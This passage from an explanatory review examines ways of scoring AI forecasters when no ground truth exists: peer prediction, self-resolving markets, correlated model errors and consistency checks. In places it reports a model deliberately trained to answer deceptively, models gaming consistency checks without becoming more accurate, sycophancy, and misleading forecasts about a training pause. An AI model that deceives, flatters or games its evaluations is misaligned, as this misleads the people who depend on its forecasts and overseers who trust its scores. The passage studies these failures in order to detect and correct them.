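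Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions for their guarantees, but they eventually pay out on what happened, so traders who share a mistake lose money. A self-resolving market pays out without waiting for the outcome, so a shared mistake can become the answer it pays out on.

There is little practical evidence that self-resolving markets work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to have predicted 75% of the replication results correctly. According to the review, this doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected payment based on the real results.

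### Two models with the same wrong answer

All these methods work best when forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose the question is whether the incident-reporting law cut serious incidents by at least 20%, and the true answer, which nobody can observe, is no. Two AI models have read the same optimistic commentary, and both say 90%. A human analyst who has studied the audits says 20%. The scorer uses each model as the reference for the other, and either model as the reference for the analyst:

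| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared gap from the reference | Brier score if we could see the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Model B | 90% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Analyst | 20% | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the models get perfect scores even though their forecast is bad, and the analyst's good forecast scores poorly. An analyst who wanted the best score would forecast 90% too.

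Peer prediction doesn't solve this, because it can score inaccurate forecasters above accurate ones. Suppose two models judge laws only by their official press releases, which are upbeat about half the time regardless of whether the law worked. The models always give the same answer, so an expert predicting one model's answer can move from 50% to nearly 100% confidence after seeing the other's, and each model earns about ln 2, or 0.69, per law. Suppose also that half the laws work, and that two analysts with independent evidence each judge about 80% of them correctly. The analysts agree on 68% of laws and earn only about 0.07 each. The models are right only about half the time but earn ten times as much. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee honest reports rather than accurate ones, because the models do report what their evidence tells them.

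### How similar are the models' mistakes?

AI systems seem to share many mistakes. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably leaked. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. All three models also leaned too far towards "yes".

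Some of this correlation would appear even between excellent forecasters, because everyone who gives an event a 10% chance has a large error when it happens. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those figures come from other research, so the difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks. The models are also old.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer models on 113 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 still made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best team of five forecasts, allowing several from the same model. The best team included Grok 4, and replacing it worsened the team's forecasts more than replacing any other member, although Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own.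 Reciprocal scoring would have penalised Grok 4 for disagreeing with the other models, even though that disagreement made it useful to the team.

A consensus of many models can also be less accurate than always answering 50%. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 94 events after all of their training cutoffs, without letting them search the web. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). Systems that can search should do better, but scoring a new model by its agreement with this panel would have rewarded it for copying poor forecasts. Douven also trained a formula to combine the 15 forecasts, which improved the score to 0.241. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unusual, and the weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy.

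Legal questions show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These questions were about what the law is, which is easier to look up than what a law will do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer, so the problem might get worse as models improve.

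Human panels are a useful check on AI forecasts only if the panelists don't consult the same models. Spiro looked for signs that AI errors had spread to Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's release and found no clear effect, but the study would probably have missed a small one.

### Peer scoring as a training signal

Qiu and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested peer scoring on AI. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Having a model 50 times larger than the expert judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test, larger models, which usually know more, also got higher peer prediction scores.

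The method therefore seems good at catching a model that gives deceptive answers when others give honest ones, but it is less clear whether it would catch a mistake that all the models make. The questions, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, had known answers, which the researchers hid during training and used to check the results. An honest model can often answer such questions correctly, but nobody yet knows the effect of next year's law.

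Researchers have also tried Bayesian truth serum, a method related to peer prediction that rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to train models not to flatter users. According to the paper, the method guarantees truthfulness only in large enough groups, and the scorer can't know how large the group must be because that depends on the participants' prior beliefs.

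For now, an evaluator using peer scoring on policy forecasts should probably keep people with good forecasting records on the panel, choose models that disagree for good reasons, and avoid giving everyone the same research notes or market price.

### Making contradictions cost money

Consistency checks test whether a single forecaster's probabilities on linked questions obey the rules of probability, so they don't need a panel. If a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, we know before the vote that at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

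Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such rules. One of them links a policy, its alternative and the overall forecast:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X).

As before, X is the incident-reporting law passing and Y is fewer than 250 serious incidents in the fifth year. Suppose an AI system forecasts a 40% chance that the law passes, and a 70% chance of Y if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for Y has to be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%. Suppose it forecasts 68% instead.

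If the system will bet at its own probabilities, a trader can take its money whatever happens. The trader sells it a ticket that pays $1 if Y happens, for 68 cents. The trader also buys two conditional tickets on Y from it, for 70 cents if the law passes and 50 cents if it fails, with a refund on the ticket whose condition isn't met. The payments on Y cancel out. Finally, the trader pays 8 cents for a bet that returns 20 cents if the law passes, which is a fair price at 40%. The trader's profits are:

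| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets on Y | −2 cents | +18 cents |
| Bet on the law | +12 cents | −8 cents |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents |

The sure profit of 10 cents matches the 10-point gap between 68% and 58%. Paleka and colleagues calculate the sure profit with a different betting rule, which penalises contradictions more heavily when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Their rule puts all ten checks on a common scale, so an evaluator can add up the violations.

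This check is only valid for conditional forecasts. Suppose a crisis is as likely as not, and a law passes if there is a crisis but not otherwise. In a crisis, the risk of disaster is 80% without the law and 40% with it. In calm times, it is 10% without the law and 5% with it. The overall risk is 25%, but the correct interventional forecasts are 22.5% if someone imposes the law and 45% if someone blocks it. The law has a 50% chance of passing, so the check weights these forecasts equally and gets about 34%, and a perfect causal forecaster would fail. Misleading forecasts can also pass. Claude's misleading forecasts about a training pause, 62% with it and 8% without, pass the check as long as its overall forecast is about 9%.

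### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions that resolved in mid-2024. They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also the less accurate ones:

| Measure | Prediction-site questions | Questions from news articles |
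|---|---|---|
| Chance of X times chance of Y given X equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Policy, alternative and overall forecast | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check that looks most useful for policy gave the researchers almost no information about accuracy. That result isn't stable, because on a second measure of inconsistency the check's correlations with accuracy were 0.77 and 0.06. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes this check, because any weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%. The same forecaster fails the check in the first row, since half of 50% is 25%. This may be part of why the first-row check did so much better.

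Even the combined score was only slightly better than a general knowledge test, so much of the correlation may reflect that more capable models do better at both tasks. The sample of forecasters was also small, and the questions resolved within months.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several linked questions and adjusts the answers to remove any sure profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. The system became more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A developer could therefore train a model to score well on the checks without making it a better forecaster.

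A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose the right forecasts are 70% with the law and 50% without it, but a system reverses them. With the same 40% chance that the law passes, its overall forecast must be 62% to be consistent. If it gives 62%, it passes the check perfectly, even though its forecasts imply that a helpful law does harm.

Consistency checks may still help find faults in long-range forecasts, for which few other tests are available. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve in 2028. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report that training a small model on OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions that AI wrote from news articles, greatly improved its results on consistency tests of long-term predictions. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities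 on past events but did not reward consistency, so the model didn't simply learn to pass the checks. This makes the improvement more encouraging. The 2028 outcomes can help show whether the model's long-range forecasts also became more accurate.
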